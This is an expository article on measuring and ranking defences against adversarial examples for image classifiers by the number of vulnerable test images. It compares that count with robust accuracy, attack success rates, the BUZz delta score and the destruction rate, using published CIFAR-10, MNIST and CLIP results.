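# Ranking adversarial defences by the number of test images that remain vulnerable

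## What makes a test image vulnerable, and what is counted

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class, such as "truck" or "automobile", from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which take the picture as a list of numbers, compute a score for each class, and output the class with the highest score as the label. Researchers test classifiers on public collections of labelled pictures, such as MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger images in 1,000 classes). A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers.

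In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a very small, carefully chosen change to an image's pixel values can make a network output a wrong label. An input altered in this way, within a stated limit, is an adversarial example, and a procedure that searches for one is an attack. The change can be too small to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made an ImageNet classifier mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

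A defence is a training method, input transformation or added component meant to make a classifier resist adversarial examples. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) sorts defences into five overlapping groups: robust training (which often means training on adversarial examples), input transformations such as JPEG compression, added randomness, combinations of several networks, and methods with a mathematical guarantee. A defence usually protects some images and not others, so comparing two defences requires a numerical measure. One simple method is to use the same test images for every defence, count how many an attacker can still turn into errors, and prefer the defence with the smallest count.

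### The threat model and the perturbation budget

The number of vulnerable test images means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) builds the threat model from assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

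For the vulnerable count the goal is any wrong label at all. (A targeted attack, which aims at one particular wrong label, is a harder task.) As to knowledge, the usual assumption is the "white-box" one: the attacker knows the classifier and the defence completely, except perhaps for small secrets such as random numbers drawn afresh for each picture. Carlini and colleagues defend this on the ground that nobody can reasonably count on a defence algorithm staying secret. What remains is a limit on the change itself. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixel values. A norm turns that list into a single size, and three norms are common:

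- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It can stay small even when many values move a little.
- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ, however much each one changes.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the threat model allows. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide these values by 255 to put them between 0 and 1. The most common budget, 8/255 (about 0.031) in the L∞ norm, therefore lets each value move by up to 8 of the original steps. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture may move at once. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, uses this budget for CIFAR-10,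 an L∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Such thresholds come from earlier work, where researchers chose them so that the true class of the picture should stay the same.

A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the L∞ budget, gives a change with an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. But an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by half its full range, about 127 steps, while the L∞ budget allows only 8. The same picture can therefore be vulnerable in one norm and safe in the other. No norm faithfully measures what people see, as Carlini and Wagner concede, and vulnerability could also be defined using other kinds of change.

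### Accuracy before and after an attack

Suppose there are N test images. Image number i has pixel values xᵢ and true label yᵢ, and f(x) is the label that the defended classifier gives to x. Let C be the number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, that is, labelled correctly with no attack. The other N − C images are clean errors. The field reports results mainly in three rates:

- Clean accuracy is C / N.
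- Robust accuracy is the share of all N images for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ of size at most ε. No change at all is one of the allowed changes, so an image must be labelled correctly to begin with.
- Attack success rate is the share of the C correctly labelled images that an attack turns into errors.

The first two rates divide by N and the third by C. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, relate them as robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives the same relation solved for the attack success rate. Any two of the rates determine the third, provided that all three come from the same attack on the same images.

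### The vulnerable image and the counting procedure

A test image is vulnerable if the defended classifier labels it correctly as it stands but wrongly after some allowed change. The vulnerable count is the number of such images:

A test image xᵢ with correct label yᵢ is vulnerable at ε if the classifier f labels it correctly, so f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, but at least one perturbation δ of size at most ε makes f mislabel it, so f(xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ. V(ε) is the number of vulnerable images in the test set.

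The altered picture must also be a valid picture, with every value between 0 and 1.

Papers differ on what it means to classify an altered picture wrongly. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that the literature compared the new label with the classifier's label for the original picture, the true label of the original, or the true label of the altered picture. They showed that these definitions can give significantly different results on an abstract learning problem with strings of bits. The difference mostly disappears for the vulnerable count. Once clean errors are excluded, the classifier's original label matches the true label of the original picture. The true label of the altered picture is also the same if the budget is small enough that no allowed change alters what the picture really shows.

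The count itself takes five steps.

1. Fix the test images. Every defence faces the same ones.
2. Fix the vulnerability criterion: the norm, the budget, the attacker's knowledge, and the rule that any wrong label is a success.
3. Run the defended classifier on the unaltered images and drop the clean errors. This leaves C images, and which ones they are will differ from defence to defence.
4. For each remaining image, search for an allowed change that produces a wrong label.
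5. Count the images for which the search succeeded.

Nearly all the work is in the fourth step, the search. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the image (or a random point near it) and computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the right label. It then shifts the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the budget if necessary, and repeats. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, now a common standard. It combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and another that only queries the classifier, without access to its inner workings.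 RobustBench runs the four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

An image counts once, no matter how many changes break it. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and images, reports attack success rates both per image and per attempted change, and the two can differ widely. If an attack tries ten changes on each of two images and only one of the twenty works, the rate per attempt is 5% but the rate per image is 50%. The count of vulnerable images corresponds to the rate per image, since an attacker needs only one change that works.

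The top defence on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard that Croce and colleagues printed had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Of the 10,000 test images, the classifier labelled 9,223 correctly, and 6,658 of those remained correct under attack, so V was 2,565. The attack success rate was 2,565 out of 9,223, or 27.8%.

AutoAttack broke 2,565 images. This number is a lower bound on V, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true figure. The defence's original developers had added a further attack to AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 66.56%, which means two more vulnerable images. The correction is tiny here but could be larger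 for other defences, and computing the exact value of V is intractable in general.

### From yes or no to a distance

An attack can search for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel an image. The size of that change is the image's minimum adversarial distance. A correctly labelled image is vulnerable at ε exactly when this distance is at most ε, so the distance determines whether the image is vulnerable at every budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses these distances to plot robust accuracy as a curve over all budgets. The curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε = 0, and V(ε) is the drop from that value at budget ε, multiplied by N. V(ε) therefore never decreases as the budget grows.

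The earliest careful treatment of the count along these lines is by Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. Their complaint was that developers trained a network on the adversarial examples found by one algorithm and then judged its robustness with that same algorithm. They wanted measures that did not refer to any algorithm, and defined three, all in the L∞ norm:

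- The pointwise robustness of a classifier at an image is the smallest ε at which some change of that size or less alters the label. This is their version of the minimum adversarial distance.
- The adversarial frequency at budget ε is the share of images whose pointwise robustness is at most ε.
- The adversarial severity at budget ε is the mean pointwise robustness among those images only. A smaller number is worse, because it means that smaller changes suffice.

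Bastani and colleagues held that frequency is typically more important than severity, since a network with low frequency is robust most of the time. They also observed that frequency corresponds to the accuracy on adversarial examples that other researchers already reported. They reserved severity for distinguishing between networks with similar frequency.

Their results give another reason to prefer frequency. To estimate the distances, they relied on the fact that a network of the common "rectified linear" type behaves as a linear function in the region around any picture. Within that region, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the nearest picture that gets the second-highest-scoring label. With ε set at 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, a small MNIST network called LeNet had a frequency of 7.15% and a severity of 12.4 steps. After two rounds of extra training on adversarial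 examples from this search, frequency fell to 5.03%, a clear gain, but severity also fell, to 11.7 steps, which looks like a loss.

A drop in severity, the average distance of the vulnerable images, does not necessarily mean that images have become easier to attack. Suppose two images have distances of 5 and 19, so that severity at a budget of 20 is 12. If a defence moves the second image to 21, that image leaves the average and severity drops to 5, although neither image has become easier to attack. Frequency avoids this problem, but it registers only crossings of the threshold, so it counts a move from 19 to 21 in full and ignores a move from 5 to 19. A ranking by vulnerable count has the same weakness, and it also depends on the chosen budget.

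Adversarial frequency also differs from the vulnerable count divided by N, because it does not leave out clean errors. It is the share of the whole test set for which a small change makes the classifier change its own label, right or wrong. An image that the classifier already mislabels therefore counts if a small change alters the wrong label. The difference is minor for LeNet, whose clean accuracy was 99.08%, so at most 92 of the 715 MNIST images behind its 7.15% frequency can have been clean errors. For the CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, with a frequency of 61.5% and a clean accuracy of 91.31%, up to 869 of 6,150 images could have been clean errors. Defences differ in how many clean errors they make, so including these errors can affect a ranking.

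### One count under several names

The vulnerable count, V, has no agreed name. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 400 papers, concluded that even a network's overall robustness lacks a settled definition. Readers usually have to derive V from other figures. It is the numerator of the attack success rate that Dong and colleagues define for untargeted attacks, which is the number of images classified correctly at first and wrongly afterwards. (Their rate for targeted attacks divides by all N images and does not require the first label to be right, so V cannot be derived from it.) V is also the gap between clean and robust accuracy, multiplied by N. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls that gap "boundary error" and defines it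 as the share of inputs on the right side of the classifier's decision boundary but within ε of it. Boundary error and natural error, the share of inputs misclassified before any change, add up to robust error, the share that are wrong either before or after an allowed change.

For the RobustBench defence with 2,565 vulnerable images, the various quantities come out as follows.

| Quantity | In terms of V | Value |
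|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable count | V | 2,565 |
| Clean accuracy minus robust accuracy | V / N | 25.65 percentage points |
| Boundary error (Zhang and colleagues) | V / N | 25.65% |
| Untargeted attack success rate (Dong and colleagues) | V / C | 27.8% |
| Adversarial frequency (Bastani and colleagues) | (V + clean errors whose label changes within ε) / N | between 25.65% and 33.42% |

The last row gives a range because the two accuracies are not enough to determine how many of the 777 clean errors have an unstable label. Carlini and colleagues note that papers also differ on whether the original image must be labelled correctly for an altered version to count as an adversarial example. Readers can therefore calculate V from a published success rate only if the paper states its denominator.

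## What the arithmetic shows about counts and accuracy

For a given defence and vulnerability criterion, a set of N test images divides into E clean errors, V vulnerable images and R robust images. The defended classifier labels a robust image correctly before and after every allowed change.

So N = E + V + R. Clean accuracy is (V + R) / N and robust accuracy is R / N. Subtracting the second from the first leaves V / N, which gives

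V = N × (clean accuracy − robust accuracy).

The attack success rate is V / (V + R). When N is fixed, two of the three group sizes determine the third, so describing a defence takes two numbers. Any ranking by a single number therefore discards information, and the measures in use differ in what they discard.

### Two meanings of "raw accuracy"

People who call the vulnerable count fairer than raw accuracy may mean accuracy without an attack or accuracy under attack. Accuracy without an attack is a poor way to rank defences. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) compared defences for CLIP, a widely used model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. Undefended CLIP labelled 85.05% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, more than any of the ten defended versions in their CIFAR-10 results. Under a ten-step PGD attack with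 an L∞ budget of 4/255, it labelled 0.00% correctly. Ranking by accuracy without an attack would put the undefended model first, although all 8,505 of the images it got right were vulnerable.

Accuracy under attack is a more serious rival, since it already takes the attack into account. It can still disagree with the count. Here are two invented defences tested on the same 10,000 images:

| | Defence A | Defence B | Better |
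|---|---|---|---|
| Clean errors, E | 500 | 1,800 | A |
| Vulnerable images, V | 3,500 | 2,600 | B |
| Robust images, R | 6,000 | 5,600 | A |
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 82% | A |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 56% | A |
| Attack success rate, V / (V + R) | 36.8% | 31.7% | B |
| Clean errors and vulnerable images together, E + V | 4,000 | 4,400 | A |

B has 900 fewer vulnerable images than A but 1,300 more clean errors, so it has 400 fewer robust images. In general, the count of vulnerable images and robust accuracy rank two defences differently whenever one has fewer vulnerable images but its extra clean errors outnumber that difference. If two defences have the same clean accuracy, the count, robust accuracy and attack success rate all rank them the same way.

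The totals also do not show whether B protects any image that A does not. The only change under B may be that 900 of A's vulnerable images and 400 of its robust ones became clean errors, in which case B has the lower count without protecting any additional images. Checking this requires image-by-image records or a comparison restricted to inputs that every defence classifies correctly. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) uses the second method to compare malware detectors.

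### Which images belong in the denominator

The last row of the table matters because some researchers count clean errors as successes for the attacker. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which deals with classifiers that tell radio transmitters apart, divides the number of altered signals that the classifier mislabels by the total number of test signals. A signal that the classifier got wrong before it was altered therefore counts as a success. This rate, (E + V) / N in the notation used here, is 40% for A and 44% for B, so A looks better. B looks better under V / (V + R), which is also called the "success rate".

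The broader formula has some merit. As Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, an attacker who wants a wrong label can return a picture unmodified if the classifier already mislabels it, and by the usual definition that attack has succeeded. They still left such pictures out of their experiments, because an unaltered picture is no use for measuring an attack or a defence. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues justify the narrower formula in much the same way, saying that they want to separate the effect of the attack from errors the classifier makes anyway.

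Excluding clean errors has a cost of its own, which is that each defence gets its own denominator. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) warns that the set of correctly labelled images may differ between models even when all of them start from the same list of test images. (In that paper N stands for the number of correctly labelled images, not the number in the test set, so a reader who multiplies a rate by 10,000 will get the wrong V.)

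The convention can even change within a paper. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers by changing one pixel as much as they liked. Their first experiment used a version of the test set from the competition site Kaggle and included pictures that the networks mislabelled. A later experiment used the original test set and only correctly labelled pictures. The success rates fell steeply:

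| Network | Kaggle version, all pictures | Original test set, correctly labelled pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% |

The denominator explains at most about 5 of the 46 points by which AllConv's rate fell. AllConv had a clean accuracy of 86.94% in the first experiment, so it mislabelled 13.06% of the pictures without any attack. Even if every one of those errors counted as a success, the rate among correctly labelled pictures would still be (68.71 − 13.06) / 86.94, or 64.0%. The same calculation gives at most 4 points for Network in Network and 6 for VGG16. Su and colleagues had also changed the test pictures (the Kaggle set contains rotated, blurred and noisy copies), the design of two of the networks and some of the search settings.

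### The case for leaving clean errors out

Many defences alter the picture or the network in ways that lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. Suppose a defence blurs every picture, and the blur alone turns 300 correct labels into wrong ones. A researcher who counts those 300 errors as successful attacks will overstate how well the attack works against the defence.

Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, built this reasoning into their definition. For them an image is an adversarial example only if it meets three conditions:

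1. The classifier gives it a different label from the image it was made from.
2. That label is wrong.
3. The classifier labelled the original image correctly.

The third condition is meant to keep accuracy lost because of the defence from distorting the attack success rate. V follows the same rule for the defended classifier.

This is a good argument about how to measure an attack, but a weaker one about how to rank defences, because the defence caused those 300 errors and anyone who uses it will face them. V leaves them out, so the comparison has to include them elsewhere.

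### Images that become right under attack

The count also prevents an error in the opposite direction. Some images that a classifier mislabels before the attack are labelled correctly after it. If there are L such images, a researcher who attacks every test image and then counts the correct labels will get R + L, not R. Subtracting this total from the number of correct labels before the attack gives V − L, which understates V. The formula at the start of this section is valid only if robust accuracy requires a correct label both before and after the attack.

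The effect is modest with ordinary classifiers. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image classifiers on 19 kinds of altered picture and calculated the attack success rate both image by image and from the drop in accuracy. The second method gave rates 3.09 percentage points lower on average, because it cannot account for pictures that were classified wrongly before alteration and correctly afterwards. They found that it still ranked the models consistently.

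The effect can be far larger when a defence tries to undo the attack. Malik and colleagues call this effect "label leakage" and study it in two defences for CLIP, AOM and Defend-CLIP. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and compares that list with a similar one for each class description. Both defences make several noisy copies of the picture, average the features of the copies, and move the original features towards and past that average. AOM does this to every picture, while Defend-CLIP does it only to those that look attacked.

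Leakage begins with the attack, which Malik and colleagues computed against CLIP without its defence. The attack pushes the features away from the true class, even when CLIP already had the label wrong. The defence then reverses the push and can overshoot, which sometimes carries the features into the true class for the first time. The picture then gets the right label only because the attacker used the true label to choose the direction of the push.

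Malik and colleagues measured this on twelve datasets with a total of 142,606 test images. Averaged over the datasets, undefended CLIP labelled 66.5% of the unaltered images correctly. When they attacked every image and tuned the defence for the highest score, accuracy was 73.5% at a budget of 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255, the largest of the four budgets. The defended model therefore seemed to do better under attack than undefended CLIP did without one, and best under the largest budget. At that budget, it correctly labelled about two thirds of the images that CLIP had mislabelled.

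A control experiment supports their explanation. They applied the same correction to the same mislabelled images without attacking them first, and almost none were then classified correctly. At the settings Defend-CLIP's developers had published, leakage was smaller but still raised measured accuracy by 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255.

For their own comparison, Malik and colleagues attacked only the images that undefended CLIP labelled correctly. This removes the leakage they describe, but the rule for V is based on the defended classifier's labels. On CIFAR-10, the model with AOM labelled 55.10% of the unaltered images correctly and 74.26% under attack at 4/255. Subtraction gives V = 5,510 − 7,426 = −1,916, which is impossible for a count. At least 1,916 images must have been labelled wrongly under AOM without an attack and correctly with one. Under the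 rule for V, these are clean errors, and R can be no higher than 5,510.

Leakage is therefore a strong reason to count image by image and to check the defended classifier on the unaltered picture first. It is not a reason to prefer V to robust accuracy as such, because strict robust accuracy, which requires a correct label both before and after the picture is altered, excludes the leaked images just as well.

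### Fewer vulnerable images through more mistakes

The main objection to ranking by V is that a defence can lower V by misclassifying more unaltered images. A clean error does not count as vulnerable, so each vulnerable image that becomes a clean error reduces V by one.

The extreme case is a classifier that ignores the picture and always answers "truck". The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so this classifier gets 1,000 images right (R = 1,000) and 9,000 wrong (E = 9,000). No change to a picture can alter its answer, so V = 0 and the attack success rate is zero. It therefore ranks first or ties for first by either measure.

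The constant classifier has a robust accuracy of 10%, which is far below any serious defence but above the 0.00% of undefended CLIP. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which a constant classifier has higher robust accuracy than a perfect one. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates every ε along the line. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. The constant classifier has a natural error of 50%, a boundary error of zero and a robust error of 50%. The example shows that robust accuracy cannot replace clean accuracy either, though it is artificial in that an allowed change can alter an input's true class, which a sensible budget for pictures should rule out.

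Milder versions of the problem occur in real results. The defence of Adam and colleagues inserts autoencoders, small networks trained to reproduce their input while removing noise, between the layers of a network. On MNIST, the LeNet network had a clean accuracy of 99.0% without the defence and 95.7% with autoencoders in every position. The success rate of the fast gradient sign attack, which takes a single step, fell from 17.6% to 14.5%. For 10,000 test images, V dropped by about 350, from roughly 1,740 to 1,390, while clean errors rose by 330, from 100 to 430. The number of robust images therefore grew by only about 20, because the loss in clean accuracy offset nearly all of the apparent gain. The defence did better against an attack that takes many steps, reducing V by about 1,700, far more than the 330 extra clean errors.

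*Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) makes a larger comparison. Its defence, BUZz, can use several networks, each given a differently transformed copy of the picture. If the networks do not all agree, BUZz returns a null label that marks the picture as adversarial. Mahmood and colleagues count a null label on an attacked picture as a success for the defence, but on an unaltered picture it is a clean error. Adding networks makes complete agreement rarer, which should lower V and raise E.

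The next table covers four of the fifteen classifiers they tested on CIFAR-10, under the attack that was generally the strongest they tried. The attacker did not know the defence's parameters and trained a substitute network. The random resizing defence, which also pads the picture, is by Cihang Xie and colleagues. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates, which have only two decimals, so the counts are approximate.

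| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Clean errors, E | Vulnerable images, V | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93% | 72% | 700 | 6,700 | 26% |
| Random resizing | 82% | 73% | 1,800 | 5,990 | 22% |
| BUZz, 4 networks | 81% | 14% | 1,900 | 1,130 | 70% |
| BUZz, 8 networks | 76% | 7% | 2,400 | 530 | 71% |

Random resizing has about 700 fewer vulnerable images than no defence, yet its robust accuracy is lower and its attack success rate is nearly the same. V, the number of vulnerable images, fell because the defended classifier got fewer images right before any attack, which left fewer to attack.

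Going from four networks to eight cuts V by more than half, from 1,130 to 530, but robust accuracy rises by only about one percentage point. Clean errors increase by 500, which offsets most of the 600-image drop in V. Someone who saw only V would think the eight-network version was twice as good.

### Reporting the count together with clean accuracy

The natural reply to the objection is to publish V alongside clean accuracy. The constant classifier would then appear with V = 0 and a clean accuracy of 10%, and nobody would choose it. E, R and every rate discussed so far can be calculated from V, clean accuracy and N.

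A defence with fewer clean errors (E) and fewer vulnerable images (V) than another ranks above it, and also has higher robust accuracy and a lower attack success rate. When one defence has the lower V and the other has the lower E, as with A and B, the choice depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do.

Suppose an attacker alters a share q of all pictures and always succeeds on the vulnerable ones, and an error caused by an attack counts w times as much as an ordinary error. A defence with E ordinary errors and V vulnerable pictures in the test set then has an expected weighted error total of E + w × q × V. This is 500 + 3,500wq for A and 1,800 + 2,600wq for B, so B has the lower total only if wq is greater than 1,300 / 900, or about 1.44.

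Because the share q cannot exceed 1, A is the better choice however common attacks are, provided all errors are equally bad. B makes sense only for a user who thinks that errors caused by an attacker are at least 44% worse than ordinary ones. That view is defensible, since an attacker will presumably pick the errors that do the most damage. But anyone who ranks defences by V alone is implicitly making an extreme version of this judgement about how bad errors are, because V gives clean errors no weight.

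For BUZz the break-even point is lower. The eight-network version makes 500 more errors on clean images than the four-network version and leaves about 600 fewer images vulnerable. If both kinds of error count equally, the larger version is better once attackers alter more than roughly 83% of the images. That figure is uncertain because the published rates are rounded.

### A combined score: BUZz's δ

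Mahmood and colleagues wanted a measure that takes both kinds of loss into account. Let p be the clean accuracy of the undefended network, γ the clean accuracy lost by adding the defence, and α the attack success rate against the defended classifier. They define

δ = γ + (p − γ)α,

where a smaller value is better. The first term is the accuracy lost without any attack. The second is the further loss under attack: the defended classifier has a clean accuracy of p − γ, and the attack destroys a share α of it.

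Since p − γ is the defended classifier's clean accuracy, (p − γ)α is V / N. If the undefended network makes E₀ clean errors, γ is (E − E₀) / N. So N × δ = (E − E₀) + V, which is the number of clean errors the defence has added plus the vulnerable count.

The formula can also be rearranged, as Mahmood and colleagues do, into

δ = p − (p − γ)(1 − α).

The product (p − γ)(1 − α) is the defence's robust accuracy (its accuracy under attack), so δ = p − robust accuracy. When all the defences in a comparison share the same undefended network, they have the same p, so ranking by smallest δ gives the same order as ranking by highest robust accuracy. For example, if p = 0.96 for both A and B, δ is 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36 for A and 0.96 − 0.56 = 0.40 for B, so A ranks first on both measures.

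So δ corrects the weakness of V by giving up V's ranking altogether. It does make it easier to see whether a defence is worth having, because an undefended network also has a δ. Mahmood and colleagues note that a defence with an equal or larger δ is no improvement on having no defence. Random resizing fails this test in their results, with a δ of 0.70 against 0.66 for no defence.

δ can be misleading when papers have different baselines. Suppose one defence starts from a network with p = 0.96 and reaches a robust accuracy of 66%, while another starts from p = 0.90 and reaches 62%. The values of δ are 0.30 and 0.28, so the second defence scores better because its baseline is lower, even though it gets fewer images right under attack.

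Mahmood and colleagues recommend comparing defences on both δ and clean accuracy, which together carry the same information as V and clean accuracy once p is known. On that basis they suggest the four-network version for CIFAR-10, even though the eight-network version has half as many vulnerable images and a slightly smaller δ (0.22 against 0.23).

### The destruction rate

Another way to compare defences starts from the altered pictures themselves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wanted to know whether adversarial examples still work after someone prints them and photographs them with a phone. They introduced the destruction rate, which they calculated as follows:

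1. Take the images that the classifier labels correctly when unaltered and wrongly after the attack.
2. Apply the transformation, such as printing and photographing, to the altered versions.
3. Calculate the share that the classifier now labels correctly.

A rate of 1 means that the transformation undid every successful attack. The rate suits its original purpose well, because Kurakin and colleagues were studying how a camera affects adversarial examples, not proposing the camera as a defence.

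Prakash and colleagues adopted the measure to rank defences. Their method, pixel deflection, replaces some randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. Earlier papers had used different networks, norms and sizes of change, so "to present a fair comparison" Prakash and colleagues reported only the share of successfully attacked images that each defence restored. Pixel deflection with smoothing had the highest rate against three of the four attacks. It restored 76.9% of the images altered by the fast gradient sign attack, compared with 47.8% for random resizing and padding. Random resizing and padding did better against DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that moves an image across the nearest decision boundary. It restored 98.3% of those images, compared with 94.8% for pixel deflection.

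The measure has one advantage over V. It gives a poor score to a classifier that always answers "truck", because that classifier restores only the trucks. But the denominator contains only images that the attack caused the undefended network to misclassify, so the rate leaves out several kinds of error. These include unaltered images that the classifier mislabels because of the defence, and attacked images that the undefended network got right but the defended one gets wrong.

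The final version of pixel deflection lost little accuracy on unaltered pictures. When Prakash and colleagues took a majority vote over ten runs, the defended network correctly labelled 98.9% of the pictures that the undefended network had labelled correctly. With hard thresholding, a cruder smoothing rule, the figure was only 39.5%. The destruction rate does not account for this difference, so, like V, it needs to be reported alongside clean accuracy.

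A restored picture may also still be vulnerable. The destruction rate is based on one altered version of each picture, and the attacks in this comparison were not adapted to the defence. If the defended classifier labels the unaltered picture correctly but some other allowed change would make it give a wrong label, the picture belongs in V, even though the destruction rate counts it as saved.

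## Comparisons of many defences under one protocol

Papers measure vulnerability in different ways, so counts from separate papers are hard to compare. One remedy is for a single team to test many defences under one protocol. The team can try to test every defence with the same test images, threat model, base network (the network that each defence modifies or retrains), attacks and running time for each attack.

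Testing every defence on the same images is easy. Applying the same threat model to all of them is also simple, but it can put some at a disadvantage, because a defence built to resist small changes to every pixel may do badly against large changes to a few. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack that succeeds outside a defence's stated threat model is useful to know about but does not break the defence. Using the same base network is harder, since some defences consist of a new network design.

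Attack effort causes the most trouble, because an attack with fixed settings is not equally strong against every defence. Carlini and colleagues point out that each attack relies on assumptions about the model, and that researchers tuned the existing attacks on existing defences. Suppose that 3,000 images are truly vulnerable under each of two defences, and that the same attack finds 95% of them under the first and 60% under the second. The measured counts are 2,850 and 1,800, although the true counts are equal. A protocol can guarantee that every defence gets the same amount of searching, but the ranking is fair only if the search finds the same share of the vulnerable images under each defence. A team can look for this problem by doubling the number of attack steps, or by trying attacks of a different kind, to see whether that finds more vulnerable images.

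### The per-image rule

Most comparisons use several attacks, so the team has to combine the results. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining them image by image, counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it.

The rule can change a ranking. Take ten images, all labelled correctly under two defences, and two attacks, X and Y:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that attack X breaks | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
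| Images that attack Y breaks | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Average number broken per attack | 4 | 5 |
| Most broken by a single attack | 4 | 5 |
| Broken by at least one attack | 6 | 5 |

Defence A looks better on average, and also when each defence is judged by its most damaging attack. Under the per-image rule, B is better, with five broken images to A's six. The per-image rule matches the definition of a vulnerable image, because an attacker with both X and Y can try each on every image and keep whichever result succeeds.

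Averaging also makes defences look stronger when weak attacks are added. If the team adds a third attack that breaks nothing under either defence, the averages fall to about 2.7 for A and 3.3 for B, while the per-image totals stay at six and five. An extra attack can never lower the per-image total but can raise it, so the team has to test every defence against the same attacks, which should be varied. Carlini and colleagues give the example of PGD and the basic iterative method, which are nearly identical apart from PGD's random starting point, so running both adds little.

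A published table that gives only one success rate per attack does not show how many images are vulnerable to at least one of the attacks. Two attacks that break four images each could together break four to eight images, depending on the overlap. Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the success rate of the strongest single attack is often very close to the per-image result. Readers without image-by-image records can therefore use the highest success rate in the table as an approximation, which may be too low but cannot be too high.

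Their other reason for the rule is that it avoids inconclusive findings of the form "A is more robust against X, but B is more robust against Y". Such a finding means little if one of the attacks is much weaker than the other.

### DEEPSEC

Ling and colleagues attempted a uniform comparison with DEEPSEC, a platform they presented in 2019 and used to test 13 defences against 16 attacks. They did not use the per-image rule. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that readers should disregard DEEPSEC's main results on defences, except as evidence about whether adversarial examples made for one network also fool another.

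One complaint was that DEEPSEC averaged results across attacks. On CIFAR-10, it gave its highest average security to a form of adversarial training called NAT, although earlier attacks had already shown that NAT was less accurate in every norm than the adversarial training with PGD of Aleksander Madry and colleagues. DEEPSEC's averages also mixed threat models, so they described an attacker who chooses attacks at random, which no real attacker would do. Carlini explained that a reported robustness of 60% means this attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a norm at random (L∞ 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0 5%) and then picking one of the attacks for that norm at random.

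Another complaint was that Ling and colleagues computed their adversarial examples against an undefended network and then tested the defended networks on the same images. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, so this test has some value. But a defence may do well merely because the defended network differs from the one attacked, so the number of images broken can be far below the true vulnerable count. Ling and colleagues had described their test as white-box, but Carlini rejected that description because a white-box attack has to run against the defence itself.

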